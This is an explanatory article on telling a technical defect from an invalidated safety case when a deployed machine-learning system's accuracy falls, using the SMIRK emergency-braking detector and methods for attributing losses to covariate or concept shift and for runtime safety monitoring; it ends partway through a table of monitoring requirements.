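# When a deployed AI system's accuracy falls: telling a technical defect from an invalidated safety case

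## What a safety case claims, and what a fall in accuracy can mean

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated operating context. The operating context is everything outside the system that affects its safety, such as the inputs it receives, the people who work with it and the traffic around it. Rules for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). Developers of machine-learning systems have begun to write them too.

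A deployed system's live accuracy is how often it is right on real cases. When this accuracy falls, the cause may be a technical defect, meaning that the running system has departed from its specification or from the approved version. Engineers can repair that. Alternatively, the system's surroundings may have changed so much that the safety case now rests on a false assumption or an unsupported claim. This invalidates the safety case even if the software runs exactly as designed. Both problems can occur together, and a safety case can also fail while accuracy stays high.

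The car industry's standards make a similar distinction, so a car can meet the standard for malfunctions and still be dangerous. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as intended but perceives its surroundings too poorly.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

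Borg and colleagues also published a complete safety case for a machine-learning component, which is rare. The component is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, the car brakes at full power. A filter between the network and the brake, called the "safety cage", rejects images unlike those in the training data.

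The top claim is that the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements in the conditions for which the team designed it. Those requirements come from the rule that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The rule addresses two hazards. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, although the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason can also kill, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it. The team derived testable requirements from these hazards. Within 80 metres the detector must recognise pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%, and false detections must not exceed 0.1% of images. Within 50 metres it may miss at most 7%.

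Sub-claims connect the top claim to the evidence. Examples are that the requirements are the right ones, that the data are sufficient, and that the people who tested the model did not help build it. The evidence for the accuracy requirement is a test on images the developers had kept out of training, in which the detector scored 94.4% within 80 metres.

Some claims in any safety argument have no supporting evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, define an assumption as a claim asserted as true without justification. One assumption, stated explicitly at the top of SMIRK's safety case, is that the earlier hazard analysis produced the correct requirements for the detector. The design also depends on other assumptions, including that the car has separate systems for dangers such as large animals.

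The conditions a system is designed for are called its operational design domain. For a driving system, these are the roads, weather, hours and traffic in which engineers specified it to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately tiny, covering only single-lane country roads with clear markings, in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Outside that domain, the safety case supports no conclusion about whether SMIRK is safe. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) lists who or what deals with a departure from the specified environment as one of the open problems of autonomous systems.

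Such a boundary is also hard to draw because people describe the domain in human terms, like fog and lane markings, whereas a neural network works on arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the conditions a network can really handle may therefore differ from the written ones. They show a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They would rather probe the model for its actual limits, but are unsure how feasible this is. If they are right, a system can leave its real domain while every written condition still holds.

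Accuracy supports only part of this structure. SMIRK went through 25 simulated scenarios in which the car would hit a pedestrian unless it braked. It recognised the pedestrian at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit two of them. One had started 20 metres away and was running towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and braking barely reduced the impact speed. Paterson and colleagues also insist on separating claims about a model's performance from the broader claims about safety, which concern the whole system, its role, its environment and its hazards.

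### Four explanations of a fall

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason why a claim might not hold a "defeater", and they distinguish reasons to believe the claim false from reasons merely to doubt it. A fall in live accuracy, taken alone, is usually a reason to doubt. To see what could lie behind one, imagine SMIRK in a real car on a real country road. (Its developers warn that nobody should ever put it there.)

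Accuracy may have fallen because the measurement changed. SMIRK's developers count a detection as correct only if the box the network draws around a pedestrian and the true box share at least half of their combined area. In one of their examples the share is 0.4, so the detection counts as an error even though the network found the pedestrian. A stricter overlap rule would lower the measured accuracy of the same detector on the same roads. The result also depends on the divisor. The 94.4% comes from dividing 149,214 correct detections by 158,066 images, some of which contain no pedestrian. Dividing by the total number of hits and misses, 152,186, gives 98.0%. If an operator's software switched from the smaller divisor to the larger, measured accuracy would drop by almost four points even if the detector made no new mistakes.

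Most people explain a fall in accuracy by assuming that the system has changed. Paterson and colleagues describe how this can happen in their worked example, a stop-sign detector. The developers train the model with one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter one, which stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision and may make it perform worse. The paper's method therefore has engineers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. If a later update made the same swap and nobody repeated the tests, the resulting fall in accuracy would be a technical defect in the ordinary sense.

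Sometimes accuracy falls because the context has changed in a way the safety case already covers. Suppose a school opens beside the road and nearly all the pedestrians are now children. Across all distances in the test images, SMIRK found 96.5% of pedestrians but only 93.8% of children, because a distant child fills very few pixels. Live accuracy really would fall, by nearly three points. The safety case would still hold, because its requirements apply only up to 80 metres, and Borg and colleagues had checked children separately within that distance and found that SMIRK detected 99.4% of them.

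Margin absorbs a change like this, and engineers can sometimes calculate it in advance. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, do so for driverless factory vehicles. From the highest acceptable probability that a vehicle loses its obstacle detection, one in ten million per hour, they calculate the highest failure rate each part can have if the others' rates stay as assumed. For the control system, that maximum is more than eight times the rate in the design. Paterson and colleagues sketch a similar margin for fog, in which the stop-sign detector's score declines steadily as the fog thickens but fails the requirement only beyond a certain density.

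Past that density, the argument no longer covers the context. For SMIRK, this could mean dusk, a second pedestrian or a road with oncoming cars. The network may be identical to the approved one, but the tests that justified its use no longer cover the conditions it operates in. Statisticians distinguish a change in which inputs occur (covariate shift) from a change in the correct answer to a given input (concept shift), but either kind may fall inside or outside what the argument covers.

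### Restoring the approved system

An operator can tell a technical defect from an invalidated safety case by asking whether the safety argument would hold in today's conditions if the system were restored exactly as approved. If so, repair may be enough. Otherwise, the operator has to rebuild the argument or restrict the system to conditions where the old argument still applies.

The question is about the restored system because a defect disturbs the safety case too. Every safety case assumes that the system in use is the system that went through the tests. A defect makes this assumption false, so in a strict sense each defect invalidates the safety case until someone repairs it. Asking about the restored system sets that temporary failure aside and leaves the failures that no repair will cure. The two diagnoses then combine freely:

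| | Approved system restored: argument holds today | Approved system restored: argument fails today |
|---|---|---|
| **Running system unchanged** | No defect and a valid safety case. The scoring rule changed, or more of the pedestrians are children. | Invalidated safety case without a defect. The car now drives at dusk. Rebuild the argument or restrict use. |
| **Running system changed** | Technical defect only. A lighter library has degraded the model. Repair it and repeat the tests. | Both. The model has degraded and the car drives at dusk. Repair it, and also rebuild or restrict. |

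The lower right-hand cell is the treacherous one, since a team that finds a real defect has an obvious reason to stop looking.

The operator can use the question only if they know where the system ends and its context begins. SMIRK's documents, for example, list clean sensors among the environmental conditions, so a dirty camera lens is a departure from the operational design domain, even though it looks like an equipment fault. Another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, provided it does so in writing before the accuracy falls.

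A "no" doesn't always mean that the world has changed, either. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) list violated assumptions as one way a safety case fails, alongside weak evidence and incompletely broken-down claims. Weak evidence and incomplete breakdowns can already be present when the case is approved. SMIRK's simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and its developers concede that more elaborate signatures might have changed the test results. If so, a fall in accuracy on real roads would show that the safety argument had been inadequate for them from the start.

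The right-hand column can also apply when accuracy has not fallen. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80 metres covered by SMIRK's accuracy requirement. If the speed limit rises to 100 km/h, it covers 111 metres in that time. The detector must then recognise pedestrians beyond 80 metres, where no accuracy requirement applies and where it missed about a quarter of the images of children. Its accuracy within 80 metres may not change. The car might still stop in time, but a safety case has to show that it would, and nobody has shown this. Ratiu and colleagues make the more general point that a claim can be false while its safety performance indicator, a live measurement tied to that claim, stays within the limit.

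Paterson and colleagues report that a hazard the original analysis had not identified emerged during the deployment of an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. The system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map, an error that would not lower its classification accuracy.

A system can also have a defect when its score is good. Without its safety cage, SMIRK's detector scores 96.1% within 80 metres, compared with 94.4% with the cage. But false detections rise from 0.015% of images to 0.21%, twice the permitted rate. An update that accidentally switched the cage off would improve the score while exposing drivers to the hazard they are least able to counter.

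### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the accuracy of the imagined car falls in November because people now drive home at dusk, and the operator calls it a defect. Engineers search the software and find something to fix, as they would in most complicated software. The car keeps driving at dusk. By spring the evenings are light, accuracy recovers, and the repair appears to have worked. The hazard remains for the following winter, and the record now contains a false explanation of the fall in accuracy. Retraining the network on recent images could also conceal the problem by raising average accuracy while the car still encounters conditions for which nobody has written a requirement.

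The opposite mistake takes a useful system away from people. If a faulty library caused the fall in accuracy, the operator could reinstall the approved version, check it and carry on. If the operator instead declares the safety case invalid and withdraws the automatic braking, drivers have only their own reactions to rely on. In the simulator, SMIRK avoided 23 of 25 collisions that would have happened without braking, so withdrawing it from roads where it worked as well would lead to injuries. Rebuilding the safety argument is also slow. Even for SMIRK's tiny domain, the method its developers followed required 34 separate items of documentation and evidence.

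A mistaken withdrawal is easier to notice than a hazard that survives a repair. Users who miss the system will complain, but no one will notice the hazard until the conditions that trigger it return. This is a good reason to restrict use while the cause of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, though it is a weaker reason when the system prevents more harm. A driver without SMIRK can still brake, but if a hospital switches off an alarm, there may be no one watching the patient.

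## How to locate the source of a fall in accuracy

An operator whose system has become less accurate should check the measurement first, then the software, and then use statistical methods. Starting with the measurement takes less work, because scoring old predictions again requires only stored files, whereas the statistical methods usually require correct answers for hundreds of recent cases. The software check should also come before the statistics because most of those methods compare one fixed model on old and new data. If the software has changed as well, errors caused by the software change will look like the effect of a change in the outside world.

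### Labels, metric and chance

Accuracy measures how often a system's outputs match the labels, the answers that people later record as correct, so it changes when the labelling rule changes. *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying changes in data, gives an example from sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A hospital that switches from the SIRS diagnostic criteria to the SOFA criteria will count different patients as having sepsis, and a model whose alerts haven't changed may appear to have got worse. If the safety case claims that the model finds sepsis by the old definition, and doctors now treat by the new one, the safety case needs to be reviewed.

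Labels also arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes a charge, and of a loan default only months after it lent the money. The recent cases that already have labels are therefore those that resolved quickly, and they may be unusually easy or hard.

To check whether a change in the labelling rule or the scoring code caused the fall, the operator can take predictions from before the fall and score them with today's rule and code. If accuracy for the old period is now as low as for the new one, the change in measurement explains the fall. Where labels arrive late, the operator needs to allow the same time for them in both periods, for example by counting only labels that arrived within thirty days of the prediction.

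Some falls in accuracy are noise. With 500 labelled cases a week, a system with a true error rate of 2.8% will have a measured error rate of 4% or more in roughly one week in fourteen.

### Replaying stored inputs

A replay test runs stored inputs through the live system and compares its outputs with those of the approved version. The operator must have kept the inputs and the approved version's outputs, and preferably a working copy of that version. If the outputs differ by more than an agreed tolerance, the running system is no longer the one the safety case describes.

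A difference between the deployed system and the approved version does not prove that a defect caused the fall. To find out, the operator can run today's inputs through the approved version. Suppose the error rate has risen from 3% to 7%, and the approved version gets 6% of today's cases wrong. Restoring it would recover one of the four lost percentage points, and the other three have a different cause.

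A replay cannot reveal a fault that occurs before the input is stored. If a car stores its camera images, replaying last spring's images bypasses the lens, so it cannot reveal a smear there. Leest and colleagues give a database example, in which a music-streaming service uses a model to predict which customers will cancel. The service computes each customer's activity by matching customer records to a log of events. If the matching fails for some customers, their activity counts become zero, and the model treats keen listeners as likely to cancel. Replaying old, correct activity counts would not reveal the fault. The remedy is to store data as early in the chain as possible, and to test sensors separately by pointing them at a known scene.

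The replay should also pass through the same servers and settings as real traffic, since a fault may affect only some machines. (Anthropic's production evaluations, which come up with Claude's degraded answers, serve this purpose.)

Language models normally pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question. If the approved version answers a question correctly nine times in ten, two runs of it will differ in correctness 18% of the time. The operator therefore has to run each version many times and compare how often the answers are right. With 200 runs of each version at around 90%, chance alone will seldom produce a gap of more than six points. A drop to 80% would stand out, but detecting a drop to 88% would take thousands of runs.

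### Comparing versions, sites, devices and dates

If the replay explains too little of the fall, the next step is to break accuracy down by software version, site, device and date. An average over all sites can hide a collapse at one of them. The paper on *dashi* recommends monitoring each source of data separately and restricting a model's use at sites where it transfers too poorly.

When and where accuracy fell often narrows the search. A sudden fall on the day of an update, only on machines that received it, suggests a defect. If machines running the old and new software do equally badly on the same streets, the update is an unlikely cause. A fall on only one of several devices in the same place suggests that the device is at fault.

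These comparisons mislead when the slices differ in more than one way. If a driver-assistance system errs on 2% of images by day and 10% by night, its overall error rate is 2.8% in a city where 10% of driving happens at night, and 5.2% in a city where 40% does. If the company installs a new version in the second city first, it will look almost twice as bad as the old one even if the two are identical. A fair comparison would test both versions in the same city at the same hours. Assigning the versions at random (an A/B test) would be better still.

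Searching many slices also produces false alarms. With 20 independent slices and a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one is 64%. Any drop found this way needs confirmation on fresh data.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

If the measurement is sound and the software is unchanged, a fall in accuracy must come from a change in the data, through a covariate shift, a concept shift or both. A covariate shift changes the distribution of the input X but not P(Y | X), the probability of each correct answer Y given the input. An example is more driving at night. A concept shift changes P(Y | X) itself, as when a new virus variant makes a symptom less predictive of hospital admission.

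Concept shift, a change in the rule linking inputs to answers, calls for a different remedy from covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a preprint on automatic monitoring, recommends retraining after a concept shift, and reweighting the data or recalibrating thresholds after a covariate shift. In Oda's tests on artificial data streams, retraining after a concept shift raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. After a covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

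### Dividing a fall between two causes

Real changes usually mix the two. Suppose the imagined driver-assistance system now does far more of its work at night and has also become worse at night:

| | Day | Night | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share of images | 90% | 10% | |
| Old error rate | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| New share of images | 60% | 40% | |
| New error rate | 2% | 15% | 7.2% |

Errors have risen by 4.4 points, and the share attributed to the change in mix depends on the order of calculation. If we change the mix first and keep the old error rates, the total rises from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the mix accounts for 2.4 points and the error rates for the remaining 2.0. It is just as reasonable to change the error rates first. The total then rises only to 3.3%, because nights are still rare, and the mix accounts for the other 3.9 points.

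The two answers differ by 1.5 percentage points, which is the 30-point increase in the share of night driving multiplied by the 5-point increase in the error rate at night. Neither change would have caused this difference alone, and arithmetic cannot determine how to attribute it between them.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method, DISDE, that avoids choosing one of these orders. It starts from the expected loss at each input x, where loss is any measure of error. This expected loss is R_old(x) under the old data and R_new(x) under the new data. The overall loss on the old data is the average of R_old over the old inputs, and the overall loss on the new data is the average of R_new over the new inputs.

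It would be natural to compare R_old and R_new everywhere, but R_old has no value at an input that never occurred in the old data. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a third distribution, S, which contains only inputs common to both periods. Writing E for an average over the inputs named after it, they split the change in loss like this:

```
E_new[R_new] - E_old[R_old]
   =  E_S[R_old] - E_old[R_old]      (from old inputs to S)
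   +  E_S[R_new] - E_S[R_old]        (change of R on S)
   +  E_new[R_new] - E_S[R_new]      (from S to new inputs)
```

The equation always holds because each of the two averages over S is added once and subtracted once. The first line is large when inputs that were always hard have become more frequent. The middle line measures concept shift. The last line is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

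For S, the paper suggests a density proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the old and new densities. In the example this gives 0.36 for day and 0.08 for night, so S consists of about 82% day and 18% night images. The steps are then:

| Inputs | Error rates | Expected error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | Old | 2.80% | |
| S | Old | 3.45% | 0.65 (mix) |
| S | New | 4.36% | 0.91 (error rates) |
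| New mix | New | 7.20% | 2.84 (mix) |

DISDE thus assigns 3.49 points to the mix and 0.91 to the error rates.

Nobody knows p and q for real images, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. They weight each old image by the classifier's estimated probability that it is new, which makes old images that look more like new ones count for more. If the classifier were trained on equal numbers of old and new images, it would give a night image an 80% chance of being new and a day image 40%, so each old night image would count twice as much as an old day image.

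The researchers tried this on a model that uses 2018 census data to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but for only 61% in Maryland. The researchers knew the cause because they had withheld education level from the model, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed 0.78 percentage points of the loss to the shift from West Virginia's population to S, 6.29 to concept shift and 1.35 to the shift from S to Maryland's population. The standard errors were between about 0.7 and 1 point, so only the concept shift was clearly distinguishable from noise. When the researchers added education level and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

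This is a good result for the method, but it also shows that whether a shift counts as a concept shift depends on which variables the analyst has recorded. Here, the shift existed because the data left out a variable that mattered. In the driving example, night errors may have risen from 10% to 15% because the nights became rainier. This is a concept shift if the data record only "day" and "night", but it may become a covariate shift if the analyst adds a column for rain.

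Cai and colleagues also analysed two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images. They used the same images and the same change of years and regions for both, and described each image by the network's own internal features. Concept shift accounted for essentially none of the first network's loss in accuracy. It accounted for 5.29 of the roughly 7 points lost by the second network, which its designers had trained to make old and new images look alike.

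### Averaging over every order

Another way to handle the problem of order is to average over every order. Game theorists call the result a Shapley value. It gives each player in a joint venture the average of what they add across all the orders in which the players could have joined. In the driving example, the players are the mix and the error rates. The mix adds 2.4 points if it comes first and 3.9 if it comes second, so its share is 3.15. The error rates add 0.5 if they come first and 2.0 if they come second, so their share is 1.25. This method splits the extra 1.5 points equally between the two.

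*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extends this to many causes. The players are the separate mechanisms that produce the data, such as the age distribution of patients and the way vital signs depend on age. For each combination of mechanisms, the method estimates how the model would perform if only those had changed, by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the combination. The shares always add up to the total change, and a mechanism that has not changed receives zero. Ten mechanisms make 1,024 combinations, so the researchers approximate the shares for larger problems.

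The researchers tested the method on hospital data, using a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die. They trained the model on four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to four in the South, using only 250 patients from the South. They removed many older patients from the training data so that the fall in performance would have one known cause. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. After the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, more than it did when they simply retrained on everything.

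The age result is credible because the researchers created that shift themselves. For the other 70% of the loss, there is no known answer to check against. The method also needs someone to supply a diagram of which variables cause which, and it assumes that every variable in the diagram has been observed. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts Y from X to explain why the diagram is necessary. The model's loss can rise by the same amount whether X causes Y and X has changed, or Y causes X and Y has changed, and data alone is generally not enough to tell which happened.

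In the driving example, the mix can account for 2.4, 3.15, 3.49 or 3.9 of the 4.4 points, depending on the method, and each figure is correct by its own definition. The mix is the larger cause under every method. But a company that would rather blame the weather than its detector could choose the method that attributes the most to the mix, so it should commit to a method before it sees the numbers.

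### Finding the responsible features and checking a replacement

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) presents SGShift, a method for locating a known concept shift by looking for the features whose relation to the answer has changed. It keeps the old model unchanged and learns a correction from labelled new cases, with a penalty that limits the correction to as few features as possible. The features that remain in the correction are the possible sources of the shift. A stricter version adds a synthetic copy of each feature, made to have no connection to the answer, and accepts a real feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

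One of their tests used records of COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant arrived. The researchers replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones so they knew which features' roles had changed. They measured how well each method ranked those features above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the simulation and the model under test were of the same type, the strict version scored 0.99 and the best competing method scored 0.81. When the types differed, the scores were 0.97 and 0.77.

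With the real outcomes, SGShift ranked respiratory failure first among the changed features, because it predicted hospital admission less strongly after Omicron. This fits the medical finding that Omicron infects lung cells less readily. But it is weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody knows which features really changed, and the COVID-19 literature is large enough that a plausible explanation could be found for many different lists. Lyu and colleagues also leave it to future work to separate real changes from drift in labels or measurement. If hospitals had begun to record respiratory failure differently, SGShift might have produced much the same ranking.

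Once operators understand the shift, they may want to replace the model with one retrained on new data. But if a hospital's imaging model is retrained on scans from another hospital's new scanners, it may become worse for patients still scanned on the first hospital's old ones. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on the change in loss on the old data by adding four quantities. Two are the gaps between each model's performance on its training data and on unseen data. The third is how much the two models' outputs differ, and the fourth is a penalty that grows with the distance between old and new inputs and with the models' sensitivity to their inputs.

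In one experiment, the researchers took an image classifier trained on photographs and made 20 candidate replacements by training it further on sketches. They counted a candidate as harmful if its loss on photographs rose by more than 0.13. A score derived from TRACE separated the harmful candidates from the harmless ones perfectly, but a simple baseline that used only the model's confidence scored 0.98 out of 1 on the same task. With only 20 candidates and one threshold, this is weak evidence that TRACE is better. TRACE also assumes a pure covariate shift, so an operator can rely on its limit only after ruling out concept shift by other means.

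### Monitors that name the shift as it happens

The methods so far compare two finished batches of data, whereas a sequential monitor checks each case as it arrives. This creates a statistical problem, because a test repeated every day will eventually raise a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a sequential test of whether a model's running average loss has risen too far above its normal level. An alarm from this test establishes that the model is doing worse but does not identify the type of shift.

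Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, also try to identify the type. Their monitor gives every case a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error. For each new case, it computes the share of older cases that were at least as strange. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor places imaginary bets that the spread is uneven. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and statisticians call the bettor's running total a martingale. The chance that this total ever grows a hundredfold is then at most 1%, so an alarm set at that level has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, no matter how often anyone checks.

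A plain version of this test also raises an alarm when the inputs change harmlessly. WATCH therefore reweights the older cases to resemble the new inputs, which makes its main test a weighted conformal martingale. It also runs a second test on the inputs alone. If only the input test raises an alarm, the covariate shift is harmless. If both tests do, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for. If only the main test does, the change is a concept shift.

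Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH, their weighted test, on survey data about medical spending, averaging results over 200 runs. When they introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 cases, only the plain test raised unnecessary alarms. When they introduced a concept shift, WATCH detected it after about 116 cases, while a comparable method that tracked errors directly took 537.

Oda's monitor has a third verdict, "incomparable", for when old and new inputs barely overlap. In 40 runs on artificial streams, it raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type of change correctly, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. It needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. Oda's reimplementation of WATCH was often much faster, reacting within about 50 cases to one kind of concept shift, but it missed three fifths of the changes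 of another kind. Because Oda designed both the monitor and the benchmark and also rebuilt the competitor, the ranking should be tested independently before anyone relies on it. Oda's companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), includes a constructed case in which a pure covariate shift looked like concept shift because the comparison model was too simple.

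The two monitors would probably give different diagnoses for the day-and-night example, where the mix and the error rates change together. Under WATCH's rule, alarms from both tests indicate an extreme covariate shift. Oda's monitor reports a concept shift whenever its measure of concept shift crosses the limit, even if the inputs have also changed strongly. An operator who reads only the name of the alarm could collect new data in response to one monitor and retrain in response to the other.

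### What no method can recover from the data

Concept shift cannot, in general, be detected without labels. The inputs look the same whether the correct answers are unchanged or half of them have flipped, so collecting more inputs doesn't help. In Oda's benchmark, a detector that used only inputs missed every concept shift. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels assume that P(Y | X) has not changed, or has changed only in some specified way. That assumption may be reasonable, but an unexpected fall in accuracy puts it in doubt.

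Late labels cause a milder form of the same problem. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, the monitor detected concept shifts exactly 1,000 cases later but detected covariate shifts as quickly as before. A lender that waits months to learn of a default may therefore make decisions for months under a rule that no longer holds.

The other hard limit is that the old and new data must overlap. If the old data had contained no night images, there would be no old error rate at night, and no way to tell whether the system had become worse at night. DISDE is invalid when old and new inputs have nothing in common, and the method of Zhang and colleagues requires every new input to be of a kind that was possible before. Partial overlap can also mislead. When Cai and colleagues trained their employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, DISDE attributed 17.21 points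 to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to concept shift. They knew this was right in that experiment, but in general the comparison for concept shift would cover only the younger group, so DISDE would attribute a change in older workers' prospects to unfamiliar inputs.

Even a perfect attribution shows only where the loss arose, not whether a technical fault or a change in the world caused it. Leest and colleagues demonstrate this with the streaming service. Customers' recorded activity can fall because they listen less or because a broken database query fails to match their records. If they listen less, more of them will cancel. If the matching has failed, they behave as before, but many customers with zero recorded activity are now active listeners, so the relation between recorded activity and cancellation changes in a way that looks like a concept shift.

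The researchers simulated both causes and used two standard methods to estimate the model's new F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that counts both missed and false alarms. One method assumes that the population has changed and the other that the recording has:

| Average error of the estimate | Listeners less active | Matching failed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change in accuracy | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
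| Assume the population changed | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Assume the recording changed | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When the assumption was false, the method did worse than simply predicting no change in accuracy, and when both causes were present, neither method beat that prediction. Leest and colleagues propose getting information from outside the input data. Engineers can make the software log whether each record found its match, then reproduce the logged failure on old cases with known answers and measure how much it lowers accuracy. In their experiments, which used simulated faults, separating the two causes this way generally improved the estimates. The approach works only for the parts of the system that engineers thought to log.

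A film of dirt on a camera lens lowers the contrast of every image, and so might a new district with pale walls and low sun. If the detector misses more pedestrians in both cases, a statistical attribution may look much the same for each. The quickest way to tell which is the cause is to wipe the lens, or to send a second car with a clean camera down the same street. If that car misses just as many pedestrians, cleaning will not help, and the operator has to check whether the safety argument covered such a street.

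## How to tell whether the safety argument still holds

An operator who has ruled out a fault still has to check whether the safety argument covers the system's current operating conditions. To do this, they need to connect each live measurement to the claim or assumption it bears on.

Suppose a car's detector misses 1% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.1% otherwise. The safety case claims that it misses at most 0.2% overall. The two test results support this claim only if heavy rain is rare enough, and the safety case assumes that 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in it. The expected miss rate is then:

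```
0.05 × 1%  +  0.95 × 0.1%  =  0.145%
```

If a share r of encounters happens in heavy rain, the miss rate is r × 1% + (1 − r) × 0.1%, which exceeds 0.2% once r exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. The claim therefore still holds when the share is between 5% and 11%, even though the assumption is false.

### Counting misses or measuring the rain

Now the company moves its cars to a wetter city, where 15% of encounters happen in heavy rain. The expected miss rate there is 0.235%, so the claim is false, even though the detector works as well in rain as it did before. The software hasn't changed, so reinstalling the approved version would not lower the miss rate.

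An operator who watched only accuracy would take a long time to discover this. In 10,000 encounters they should expect about 23.5 misses, against a claimed limit of 20, and chance could explain that gap. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 24 or more pedestrians in about one in five batches of 10,000 encounters, and the cars in the wet city would miss 20 or fewer in more than one in four. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 107,000 encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess.

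The change in the rain share is obvious much sooner. About 1,500 of the 10,000 encounters would happen in heavy rain, whereas the safety case assumed 500 and its claim holds up to about 1,110. After 500 encounters, the operator would expect just over one miss, but about 75 encounters in heavy rain, compared with a limit of about 56. Rain comes in spells, so a single wet week isn't enough to draw conclusions from, but a few months of records would be.

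Rain is also easier to measure than missed pedestrians. A rain sensor gives a reading at once, but a car doesn't log a pedestrian it failed to detect. Someone has to find that pedestrian in the recordings, or another sensor has to pick them up.

Monitoring the assumptions can therefore give an earlier warning than monitoring accuracy, but an operator needs to do both, because the 11% limit depends on the two miss rates from the tests. If the miss rate outside heavy rain doubled to 0.2%, the overall rate would reach 0.24% even if heavy rain stayed at the assumed 5%, and an operator who tracked only the share of heavy rain would not detect the change.

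### Indicators tied to claims

Engineers have traditionally written a safety case to get a system approved, and then left it alone. On this view, if experience in operation forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*). *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) instead proposed the dynamic safety case, which engineers keep re-examining for as long as the system is in use. Its cycle includes identifying the sources of uncertainty and using operational data to update confidence in the affected claims, according to Herd and Heinemann (2026) in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*.

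UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such monitoring through safety performance indicators, each of which ties a live measurement and a threshold to one claim. In the wet city, the measurement could be the share of encounters in heavy rain, with a threshold of 8%, which would leave some time to act before the claim fails at 11%. The accuracy figure on a company's dashboard becomes a safety performance indicator only once someone has written down which claim it supports and how low it may fall.

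The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of them beforehand. Collisions are a lagging indicator and the rain share is a leading one. Ratiu and colleagues report that lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600. The standard also highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what later happened, so that engineers can correct the leading indicators. For example, if the rain share rose but misses did not, the test results for rain may have been too pessimistic.

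It also requires the operator to record which version of each component produced the data. Without this record, nobody could compare versions to diagnose a fall in accuracy.

### Deriving monitors from possible challenges

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) bases monitoring on the safety case, whereas companies often monitor whatever data they happen to have. Before deployment, engineers go through each part of the safety argument and ask what foreseeable event in operation could defeat it. They write each answer down as a "challenge claim" and name the evidence that would support it. Then they decide what to monitor to detect that evidence, and what reading will count as a trigger.

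The paper works through a self-driving car's object detector. Some of the results are:

| Part of the argument | Possible challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse in operation | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% above the rate in tests |
| The test cases cover the operating context | The real context is different | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
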